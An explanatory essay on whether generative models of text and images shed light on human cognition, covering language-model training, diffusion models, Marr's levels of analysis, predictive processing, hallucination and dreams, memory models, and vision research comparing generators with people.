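# What generative models of images and text tell us about human cognition, and which abilities machines find hard

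## How generative models work and what it takes to explain a mind

A generative model is a computer program that learns the regularities of some kind of data, such as English prose or photographs, well enough to produce new examples of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative models of text, while DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion generate images. Engineers built these programs as products, without a theory of the brain in mind. But they write, draw and answer questions much as people do, and psychologists, linguists and philosophers have begun to treat them as evidence about the human mind.

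The evidence is supposed to support two claims. The first is that generative models inform theories of mind. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and professor of psychiatry, defends this claim for text in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). Sripada argues that prediction is such a powerful training signal that it led language models to many of the representations and processing strategies that people have. He therefore considers the models our "cognitive cousins" rather than an alien kind of intelligence. In The Technium's *Dreams are the Default for Intelligence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly conjectured that brains produce dreams, and perhaps waking sight too, with much the same algorithms as image generators. His idea is related to predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives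 by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors.

The second claim is that machines copied perception-like abilities, which people use quickly and without explicit steps, before they could copy formal reasoning, which follows rules and lets anyone check each step. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024) used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 (intuition and habit) and System 2 (deliberate reasoning), and held that neural networks were fairly good at the first and weaker at the second. *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) had made the same division, with image classification and speech recognition on one side and reasoning and planning on the other.

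Language models soon became good at mathematics too, reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). This doesn't refute the claim, which is about which abilities came first. But the claim also has to be reconciled with Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match one-year-olds at perception and movement.

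Both claims assume that what a machine does, or does easily, bears on how people think. This is far from obvious. A pocket calculator beats every schoolchild at long division, but psychologists don't use its circuits to explain how children think. Carroll suggested to Sripada that language models may have rediscovered the mechanisms of human thought, or may have found another way to produce the same outputs. The neuroscientist David Eagleman took the second view of image generators in Stanford HAI's *What DALL-E Reveals About Human Creativity* (2023), saying they achieve "weirdly similar" results by very different techniques. To choose between these views, we need to know something about how the programs work and agree to some extent on what would count as explaining a mind.

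### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "so long and thanks for". Given those words, the network returns a probability for every possible continuation: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your", 0.08 for "that", and almost zero for "wasn't".

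The program writes by drawing one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the phrase and runs the network again on the longer phrase, which gives new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. It repeats this until the text ends. Everything a chatbot writes is produced this way, but the process still allows for looking ahead. Sripada cites work by the AI company Anthropic on a model completing a rhyme for "grab it", in which researchers found the word "rabbit" represented inside the network before the model had produced the words leading up to it.

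Strictly speaking, the units in the loop are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The split looks odd because the scheme is based on how often strings of characters occur and ignores grammar. The network receives a numerical label for each token and normally gets no direct information about the letters inside it. Sripada uses this to explain why language models famously failed to count the letter R in "strawberry". Carroll had taken that failure as good evidence that the models do not think as people do, but if Sripada is right, it is mostly evidence about their input.

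The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which can encode some of the token's meaning. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind all the leading language models, every layer contains an operation called attention that moves information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may at first encode features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the passage, the animal features can disappear in later layers. The last layer converts the final vector into a list of probabilities for the next token.

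None of this works until training has set the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. Training repeats this process over billions of tokens from web pages and books. After each prediction, the training program compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

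Surprisal measures how far off a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word $w$ that actually came next, in the context $c$:

$$s(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid c)$$

If the model gives a word probability 0.25, the word's surprisal is 2 bits, because $0.25 = 2^{-2}$. That is as much information as the result of two coin tosses. In the phrase above, "all" would carry about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6, while a word the model was certain of would carry none. Surprisals add up, so a word made of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, also has a surprisal of 2 bits. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average surprisal of the training text.

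Many kinds of knowledge help in predicting the next word of a text. Knowing some arithmetic makes it easier to predict the word that follows "The square root of 4 is", and knowing that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers makes it easier to continue a list of them. This is why a program trained only to continue text can end up answering questions about botany.

### What later training adds

After this first stage, called pretraining, a network mostly just continues text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. A further stage matters more for the second claim. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a final number or a formal proof, and reward it for getting them right. This is called a verifiable reward. The training produces a reasoning model, a language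 model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls influential. For each question its system, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced 16 answers complete with working. A simple program gave each answer a reward $r_i$, based on whether the final result was correct and whether the working stood in the required format. The system then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

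$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring format, the mean reward is 0.25. Each right answer then scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. Over 10,400 rounds, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, though DeepSeek had rewarded none of that and had shown the model no human solutions at this stage.

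The formula gives a reason to doubt that this reasoning came from nothing. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from, so the method strengthens what the model can already do some of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from a base model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which presumably included many worked solutions.

### Turning noise into pictures

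Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures and make a new picture by starting from pure noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein invented the first one at Stanford in 2015. According to the Stanford HAI article, he and the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli had been studying the physics of systems out of equilibrium, and saw that a neural network might learn to reverse the process that turns data into noise.

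Training starts from an ordinary picture $x_0$. The program generates random static $\varepsilon$ of the same size and mixes the two:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon$$

The mixture is mostly picture at low values of $t$ and mostly static at high values. The network receives the mixture and the value of $t$, and has to estimate the static. The program measures the squared difference between this estimate and the real $\varepsilon$, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats the process with another picture. The static is new every time, so the network cannot memorize it. It can only do well by learning what pictures tend to look like, so that it can attribute the rest of the mixture to noise.

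Generation reverses this process. The program starts with pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats, often for dozens of steps. The early steps set the broad areas of light and dark, and the later ones fill in texture. Because there is no original picture under the static, the result is a new picture that fits the regularities of the training set.

A text prompt steers the process at every step. The network trains on pictures paired with captions, which are converted into vectors, and learns to estimate the noise in a picture given its caption. Given "a baboon sailing a colorful dinghy", it treats as noise whatever does not look like part of such a scene. Many systems strengthen the prompt's effect by computing one estimate with the prompt and another without it, then pushing the picture further in the direction in which the two differ.

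At a high level, generative models of text and images do the same thing. Bengio and Whitammer describe both as networks that represent $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of some content $Y$ given a context $X$, and draw samples from it. In a text model, $Y$ is the next token and $X$ is the text so far, while in an image model, $Y$ is a picture and $X$ is a caption.

### Three levels of explanation

Cognitive scientists who ask whether generative models resemble the mind usually use a framework from the vision researcher David Marr. According to Marr (1982), completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the device represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical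 machinery.

Addition on an abacus and on a computer chip illustrates the differences between Marr's levels well, though his own example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, a single account covers both devices, including such rules as that the order of the numbers makes no difference and that adding zero changes nothing. Their procedures differ. To add 7 and 5 on a simple ten-bead abacus, the user clears ten beads from the units rod, leaves two, and pushes up one bead on the tens rod, which makes a single carry. The chip works in binary, where 0111 plus 0101 gives 1100, with three carries. The machinery also differs, since the abacus uses beads on rods and the chip uses transistors.

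Someone who saw only correct sums could never tell the two apart, but mistakes are more informative. If the abacus user forgets the carry, 7 plus 5 comes out as 2, wrong by ten. If the chip drops its first carry, the result is 10, wrong by two. Marr relied on this kind of evidence because he had observed that different algorithms fail in radically different ways under pressure. Experiments on human vision convinced him that the brain did not use his first algorithm for depth perception, devised with Tomaso Poggio, though the computational theory behind it stayed the same.

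Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. Developers choose a model's training objective, so the analysis can start there and predict how the model will behave. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that ought not to matter. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. People also like round numbers, but an adult who can count 30 letters can generally count 29, which suggests that GPT-4 and people do this task differently.

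The middle level is the least understood. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, engineers know the hardware of a language model and can write down every matrix multiplication it performs, yet they often cannot say what procedure the trained weights carry out. Sripada's claim about shared processing strategies and Kelly's claim about shared algorithms are both largely about this level.

### Predicting, proving possible, explaining

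A model can predict behaviour very well without explaining it. The standard example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the motions of the planets with epicycles, circles riding on circles. Enough epicycles can approximate any path, so their success did not explain why planets move as they do. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) report that critics who regard neural networks as general-purpose pattern fitters often make this comparison. They consider the critics short-sighted, but the distinction between prediction and explanation is sound whatever one thinks of neural networks.

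*surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that similar outputs can come from different processes. The team took 3,085 sentences with the last word missing, for which earlier researchers had collected people's completions, and computed the probabilities that several small language models gave to those completions. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. The team then read off a provisional prediction at each layer. In GPT-2 the predictions shifted sharply just before the output, while in Pythia they built up gradually. The team suspects that this difference comes from the geometry of Pythia's vectors, so the models may differ more in how they encode information than in how they compute predictions. Still, if two transformers of similar size can agree this closely through different processes, agreement between a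 transformer and a person is weak evidence that they share one. The models' agreement with people was also much weaker, with a correlation of 0.45 at best.

A model can be useful even if nobody claims that it works like a human mind. It can serve as an existence proof, showing that an ability can arise in a certain way. For example, a program that learned grammar from word statistics without inborn rules would refute the claim that no learner could, however children learn it. Ong (2024) explains in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* that such a success shows that certain conditions are sufficient for an ability, but not whether they are necessary. The proof also requires knowing what the model was trained on, because a model trained on the test and its answers demonstrates only memory.

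A model's failure proves much less, because the ability may not require whatever the model lacks, and the next model may succeed without it. The second claim is vulnerable to this problem because it is based on what machines could not yet do. In March 2024, Bengio and Whitammer suspected that something important was missing from networks that reason badly. By January 2025, DeepSeek had raised a language model's contest score fivefold using a different reward and the same basic kind of network.

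Comparing a model with people in any detail takes one more ingredient. Models put out probabilities, and people produce reading times, button presses and brain signals. A linking hypothesis is the stated rule that connects the one to the other. The best-known example belongs to surprisal theory, which holds that the effort $D$ of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal:

$$D(w \mid c) \propto -\log p(w \mid c)$$

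Each halving of a word's probability should therefore add the same amount to a reader's time. If a word with probability 0.25 slows readers by 8 milliseconds (an invented figure), then one with probability 0.125 should slow them by 12, and one with probability 0.0625 by 16.

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, point out that the probability in the surprisal formula is supposed to be the reader's own, but researchers substitute a language model's because they cannot observe the reader's. If the fit is poor, the formula may be wrong, or the model may be a bad stand-in for the reader. Researchers also have to choose which units of text to measure. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", a standard scheme among linguists splits it into "do" and "n't", and a reader may treat it as one word.

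A linking hypothesis is worth having because evidence can show it to be wrong. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) follows a procedure that tests one. The researchers first measure how reading time rises with surprisal on ordinary sentences, allowing for the length, frequency and position of each word. They then use that relationship to predict reading times for garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong analysis that they must revise. The classic example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "fell" makes no sense until the reader realizes that somebody raced the horse. If surprisal captures all of the difficulty of reading, the relationship measured on ordinary sentences should also predict the delay at "fell".

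## The case from images: perception, imagery and dreams as generation

The idea that the brain generates what it sees is much older than image generators. In 1867 Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, argued that the brain has to infer the likely causes of the signals from the senses. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, note that this inference requires a generative model of the world. To infer a cat from a pattern of light and dark, the brain needs some idea of what patterns cats produce.

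Modern versions of the theory usually start from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the sensory input and $z$ is a possible cause, the rule gives the probability of that cause:

$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(x \mid z')\,P(z')}$$

Perception depends more on expectation when the input is worse. Suppose you see a dark shape in a dim hallway, where such shapes are usually a bag (90%) and sometimes the cat (10%). If the cat would look like this 60% of the time and the bag 20% of the time, the probability that you are looking at the cat is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. In near darkness, the cat and the bag would look about the same, so the probability would fall back to about 10%.

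Real scenes have too many possible causes for the brain to add up, so it would need a shortcut. One proposal is analysis by synthesis, which Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) describe in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*. The brain uses rough features of the image to form a hypothesis, generates what that hypothesis predicts, and compares the prediction with the input. In predictive processing, this happens continuously, with higher brain areas sending predictions down to lower ones. In some versions, the lower areas send back only the errors. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, calls this efficient because it removes redundant information from the signal.

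Everyday vision gives the theory some support. Gershman points out that we see in fine detail only in a region about twice the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, and that each eye has a blind spot with no receptors. Yet people experience a complete and detailed scene, so something must supply what is missing, or at least the impression of it.

The philosopher Andy Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, compares this picture of the brain with generative AI. ChatGPT learns to predict text, and the brain learns to predict the signals from its own eyes, ears and other organs. Because words also describe how things look, taste and sound, Clark thinks it is too simple to say that a chatbot models text while a brain models the world. He thinks the deeper difference is that brains predict in order to act.

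### Seeing things when the eyes fail

If the brain generates what we see and the senses constrain it, people who lose sensory input should hallucinate, and sometimes they do. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight, typically to eye disease, and have vivid hallucinations of people, animals or whole scenes. They are otherwise mentally healthy and generally come to realize that the visions are unreal. According to Reichert and colleagues, about 15% of visually impaired patients have such complex hallucinations, and about 50% have simpler ones, such as flashes and dots.

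People with healthy eyes can also hallucinate when they are deprived of sight. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 people with normal sight wore opaque blindfolds for five days. Ten hallucinated, most starting within the first 24 hours. They saw anything from spots of light to landscapes and faces.

Reichert and colleagues modelled the syndrome with a deep Boltzmann machine, a layered network that learns to generate the kind of data it receives. They trained it on simple black-and-white images and then took the input away. Real neurons that lose their input become more excitable over hours or days, which restores their usual rate of firing, and the team made its artificial neurons do the same. This adjustment can keep perception working when the input is poor, but when the input is gone it overcompensates, and the network produces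 images of the objects it has learned.

### Is dreaming the default?

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly conjectures that the brain's perceptual machinery dreams all the time. During the day, the stream of data from the eyes works like a constant series of prompts that keeps the dream tied to the world, and conscious attention acts as a second check. At night the prompts fade and the dream continues without these constraints. If so, he says, every animal with eyeballs should dream.

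Charles Bonnet syndrome and the blindfold experiment support Kelly's conjecture less well than they first seem to. If only the senses held the dream back, closing your eyes should release it at once. The blindfolded volunteers mostly took hours to hallucinate, as expected if neurons compensate slowly. Most people with failing sight never see complex scenes at all, and *High-Density EEG in a Charles Bonnet Syndrome Patient* reports that nobody has a satisfactory explanation of why some blind patients hallucinate and many do not. Kelly could answer that attention also holds the dream back, but that would make the conjecture hard to test.

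Kelly's argument from AI rests on three resemblances between dreams and the output of generators in 2023. Both seem to come from somewhere other than the person's will. Both are vague until someone attends to a detail, which then appears immediately. And both are realistic for a moment but soon stop following a coherent story.

The drifting plots are the resemblance most likely to disappear as generators improve. If a video model could keep a story coherent for an hour, it would no longer share this trait with human dreams, which would still wander. This wouldn't refute Kelly, because he expected engineers to tame the machines' dreaminess. But if his view fits both drifting and coherent plots, then the drifting is a weak test of it.

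Drift was weak evidence in any case, because it has too many possible causes. In one party game, each player adds a sentence to a story after seeing only the previous one, and the story drifts wildly even though the players are awake. Any process that keeps poor track of what it has already produced will drift, whatever algorithm it uses. Marr's method of learning about an algorithm from its mistakes works best when the mistakes are peculiar, such as a sum that is wrong by exactly two.

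The resemblance about detail has a different problem, because a diffusion model refines the whole picture together, whether or not anyone is looking at a particular corner. The last resemblance is that dreams and generated pictures both seem to come from outside our will, but any process we can't observe in ourselves would seem that way. The best remaining evidence for Kelly comes from blindness and blindfolds, and does not depend on AI.

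### How the brain might tell real from imagined

Generation alone doesn't explain why some of the brain's inventions feel real. In Gershman's example of a bathroom with patterned wallpaper, you seem to see the pattern in the corner of your eye, where your vision is poor. You are just as sure that the pattern continues behind your head, but you have no experience of seeing it there, so confidence can't explain the difference.

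Gershman borrows an answer from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Two networks train against each other. The generator produces fake pictures, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and fake ones and has to tell them apart. In simplified form, the best possible discriminator calls a picture $x$ real with probability

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{fake}}(x)}$$

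If a kind of picture is three times as common among the real pictures as among the generated ones, $D$ is 0.75. Once the generator matches the real pictures perfectly, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Gershman suggests that the visual system is the generator and that we experience as real whatever passes the discriminator. On this account, the brain's simulation of wallpaper is good enough to pass at the edge of vision but not behind the head.

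The theory also offers an account of delusions. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know. One explanation is that familiar faces no longer trigger the usual bodily response, but some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also lack this response and don't have the delusion. In Gershman's terms, both groups have a faulty generator, but only the Capgras patients have a discriminator that accepts its output. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* similarly suggests that in Charles Bonnet syndrome, the damage lies early in the visual pathway and may spare the regions that check whether an experience came from outside.

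Gershman himself calls the discussion "rampantly speculative", and later work shows how loosely the evidence constrains it. He places the discriminator in the front of the prefrontal cortex, which is active when people judge whether they saw something or only imagined it. *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators* instead proposes that a type of cell found throughout the cortex fills this role. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the discriminator is the same pathway that carries visual signals up from the eyes.

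Deperrois and colleagues implemented their version as a network that cycles through three phases. In the waking phase, it receives photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, learns to reconstruct them, and stores compressed versions as memories. In the phase that imitates non-REM sleep, it replays single memories with parts of the picture blocked out. In the phase that imitates REM sleep, when people have their strangest dreams, it mixes several memories with random noise to generate a new picture. One pathway learns to recognize this picture as internally generated, while the other learns to generate pictures that the first will classify as external.

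After 50 rounds of training, the network's dreams looked much more like its waking input than they had at first. The network needed the REM phase to learn representations organized by kind of object, and the non-REM phase made those representations more robust. This shows that dreaming could in principle help a brain form concepts, a purpose that Kelly's conjecture doesn't give it. We don't yet know whether real dreams serve that purpose.

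### Remembering as generating

Memory may be the best place to look for a generator in the brain. People reconstruct past events when they recall them, and they make characteristic mistakes. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, tried to explain both with two networks. One represents the hippocampus, the brain structure that records new events, and can store a picture after one exposure. The other represents the neocortex and learns slowly. It is a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them.

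In one simulation, Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 simple scenes in the hippocampal network. They then fed it random noise, which made it reactivate stored scenes, much as the hippocampus replays past activity during rest. They trained the generative network on 10,000 of these replays. The generative network could then complete a scene from a fragment and produce scenes it had never received, so one mechanism served both memory and imagination.

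The model makes some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. When it recalled handwritten digits, they came out closer to a typical example, so two different 4s looked more alike than the originals. When Spens and Burgess gave it scenes viewed from unusually close or far away, it remembered the viewing distance as closer to normal, as people seem to do (though psychologists still argue about this effect). They also simulated a classic experiment in which people study a list of related words and then often remember a word that was never on it. The model made the same error and, like people, made it more often with longer lists.

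Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep old ones. In the model, this is because the generative network has already learned the old memories from replay. If the damage also cuts the route back to the sensory areas, the patient can still know facts about an old event but can't re-experience it.

These results are better evidence than Kelly's resemblances because the mistakes are specific and psychologists had measured them in people beforehand. But we can't tell from them which generative model the brain uses. Spens and Burgess call their choice of network illustrative and expect others to behave similarly. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), they replaced that network with language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, to simulate events that unfold over time. In this version, the hippocampus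 stores the gist of a story plus its most surprising details, and the language model fills in the rest.

Theories of the generative brain have followed the engineering of generative models fairly closely. Reichert and colleagues used a Boltzmann machine in 2013. Gershman and then Deperrois and colleagues used adversarial networks, and Spens and Burgess used an autoencoder and then language models. *In Search of Dispersed Memories*, published in 2024, treats diffusion models as memory networks and suggests that replay trains them too. Each approach explains some of the facts. Their agreement supports a claim at Marr's computational level, that the brain learns the regularities of its experience and can generate from them. It gives little support to Kelly's claim that brains and image generators share an algorithm, because the models use different algorithms.

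### Image generators as models of sight

A more direct test is to make an image generator recognize objects and compare its answers with people's. Jaini and colleagues did this with three generators: Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, and Parti, which produces a picture piece by piece as a language model produces text. For the diffusion models, they took a test image $x$, added noise to get $x_t$, and asked the model to restore it under a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this for every possible label $y$ and chose the label whose restoration $\tilde{x}$ came closest to the original:

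$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level, and the average runs over many noisy versions. This is close to literal analysis by synthesis, since the model tests each hypothesis by generating what that hypothesis predicts. Ordinary image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they go straight from the image to a label without generating anything.

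The human data came from 90 people and 85,120 trials with distorted or altered pictures. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clocks. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time, a percentage known as shape bias. Most discriminative models classify by texture, and one standard network had a shape bias of 21%. The three generators scored between 92% and 99%.

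Jaini and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is how far a model and a person go wrong on the same pictures, corrected for chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, they will agree by chance on 68% of pictures, either both right or both wrong. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, a record at the time, compared with 0.43 between two people.

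Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse, a fourth generator that replaced Parti in this test, also handled a few illusions. They could restore the famous duck-rabbit drawing as either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, with the animal where people see it. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the prompt had already named the animal. Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti were considerably worse than people at recognizing rotated objects.

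Generation may not have been the reason for the human-like results. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen's test pictures had been shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and much of the texture. They gave shrunken or blurred pictures to OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches pictures with text, without retraining it. The table combines their results with those of Jaini and colleagues.

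| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.26 | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 0.23 | 92% | 58% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

The blurred pictures made a non-generative model more human-like than Imagen. Wolff and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is much less sensitive to fine detail at such short exposures. The blur that worked best roughly matches this loss, so the model may have become more human-like because its input was closer to what people saw.

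Blur doesn't fully explain the preference for shape, because Stable Diffusion and Parti worked from larger pictures, of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels, and still went by shape more than 90% of the time. Generation, or something else about these models, may well encourage attention to shape. But the errors of Stable Diffusion and Parti were no more human-like than those of OpenCLIP with ordinary pictures. The claim about human-like errors therefore rested on Imagen alone, and blur is enough to explain Imagen's result.

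The models in the table also differ in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed these differences by training one kind of network with different mixtures of two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards the network for modelling what pictures look like, and $\mathcal{L}_D$, rescaled to make the two comparable, rewards it for naming them correctly. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is purely discriminative, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is purely generative. The team trained 11 versions and compared them with people on six benchmarks. On every benchmark, a mixture of the two objectives matched people best. The best value of $\alpha$ was about 0.3 for matching the parts of a picture that people find informative, and about 0.8 for matching how much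 people disagree over ambiguous pictures. For the other four benchmarks, it was mostly around 0.5 or 0.6.

One of the benchmarks overturned an earlier finding that a generative network predicted people's judgments of glossiness better than a discriminative one. The two networks in the earlier work had different designs. With the design held fixed, the purely discriminative network beat the purely generative one, and an even mixture beat both.

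The poor results at the generative end are partly due to the setup, because a network with $\alpha = 1$ never learns to name anything and several of the benchmarks require naming. The poor results at the discriminative end are more informative, because adding some generative training made the same network more human-like. This fits predictive processing, which holds that recognition and generation work together. The experiment doesn't support the stronger view that vision is only generation.

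### Pictures from brain scans

When a person looks at a photograph in a brain scanner, a computer can produce a recognizable version of it from their brain activity, often with a diffusion model. This doesn't imply that the brain itself runs anything like diffusion.

*Making Your Dreams A Reality* (2025) gives a formula for its own system that makes the reason clear:

$$I = G(E(F))$$

$F$ is the brain scan, $E$ is a program that translates the scan into a description of the picture, and $G$ is a generator that turns the description into an image $I$. The brain contributes only $F$. The diffusion happens in $G$, on a computer, and would happen in the same way if a person had typed the description. When a police artist draws a good likeness from a witness's description, the drawing shows that the witness remembered the face, but not what form the memory takes. Likewise, an accurate $I$ shows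 that the scan contains information about the picture, but not that the brain uses diffusion.

An image generator can make a picture look better than the brain signals behind it justify. In *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, people steer a drawing with signals from electrodes on the scalp, and Stable Diffusion then turns the rough result into a realistic robot or desk lamp. The researchers warn that this last step adds content unrelated to the brain signals and should not be taken as better decoding.

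*MIRAGE* is a system that learns only from brain scans of people looking at pictures, but can reconstruct pictures that people imagine. This means that the brain represents seen and imagined pictures in partly the same way. Leading decoders built for seen pictures do badly on imagined ones. MIRAGE did better by using a simpler translation from brain activity, a coarser description of the image, and guidance from text. The need for a coarser description fits the idea that imagination is a fainter version of sight. *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* describes voluntary imagery as perception in reverse, with activity that starts in frontal areas and runs down to the visual cortex.

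*Making Your Dreams A Reality* applies the same approach to sleep. The researchers train a decoder on scans of awake people looking at pictures, then apply it directly to scans of sleepers. A reconstructed dream can be checked only against what the sleeper remembers, whereas a reconstructed photograph can be compared with the original. A diffusion model will also produce a convincing picture even when the description it receives is mostly noise.

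The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks an image generator might itself have mental imagery if imagery is defined as any perceptual processing not triggered by a corresponding sensory stimulus. He argues that a generator develops connections for perceptual tasks and then reuses them when given a prompt. This fits diffusion models fairly well, since the network that learned from noisy photographs later works from pure noise, and Jaini and colleagues showed that it can also recognize objects. But the definition covers so many mechanisms that a generator could meet it without its imagery working like ours.

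### The missing ingredient of action

Clark's main objection would hold even if brains and generators used similar algorithms. He has learned that treading on his cat's tail causes a wail, some squirming and possibly a scratch. He also sees his furniture whenever he sees his cat, but he knows that neither causes the other. Creatures that act can learn to tell causes from coincidences by intervening. A language model gets only what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions, and it can't run new experiments of its own.

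Clark wrote this in January 2024 and allowed that future systems might test their predictions by acting. Some generative AI systems can now do this. Many language models work as agents. A model writes code, a computer runs it, and the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. Training reasoning models such as DeepSeek's also involves a kind of action, because the results of a model's own attempts change its weights.

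But this reply covers less than it seems to. When an agent reads an error message, it can change its plan, but its weights stay the same unless developers train it on the result. A person who treads on a cat learns from the experience without anyone's help. The reply also doesn't apply to image generators, the systems Kelly compared with dreams, because a model like Stable Diffusion gets no feedback after it produces a picture.

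Clark also mentions that brains predict the state of the body, so that people get thirsty before they are dangerously short of water. These predictions matter to a person because survival depends on them. A coding agent has nothing comparable, although Clark sees no obvious reason why a machine never could.

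## The case from language: what a network can learn from text alone

Long before computers, philosophers thought no machine could hold a conversation. René Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might be built to utter words, even words that suited what had just happened to it. But he thought it could never rearrange its words to answer whatever people said, "as even the most stupid men can do". The linguist Noam Chomsky later called this ability the creative aspect of language use. People pick a sentence that fits the situation from all those their grammar allows, and nothing around them dictates the choice.

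Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, borrows an example from his colleague Richard Lewis. If you passed a clown juggling iPhones, you could comment on it at once, and you would describe it differently to a friend than to a police officer. No list of stored replies could cover such cases, because even with only 20 sensible choices at each word, there would be about 10 trillion ten-word sentences to store. Chomsky wrote in *Language and Mind*, first published in 1968, that science was no closer than Descartes had been to explaining how people find fitting things to say in new situations, and he thought it might never explain it.

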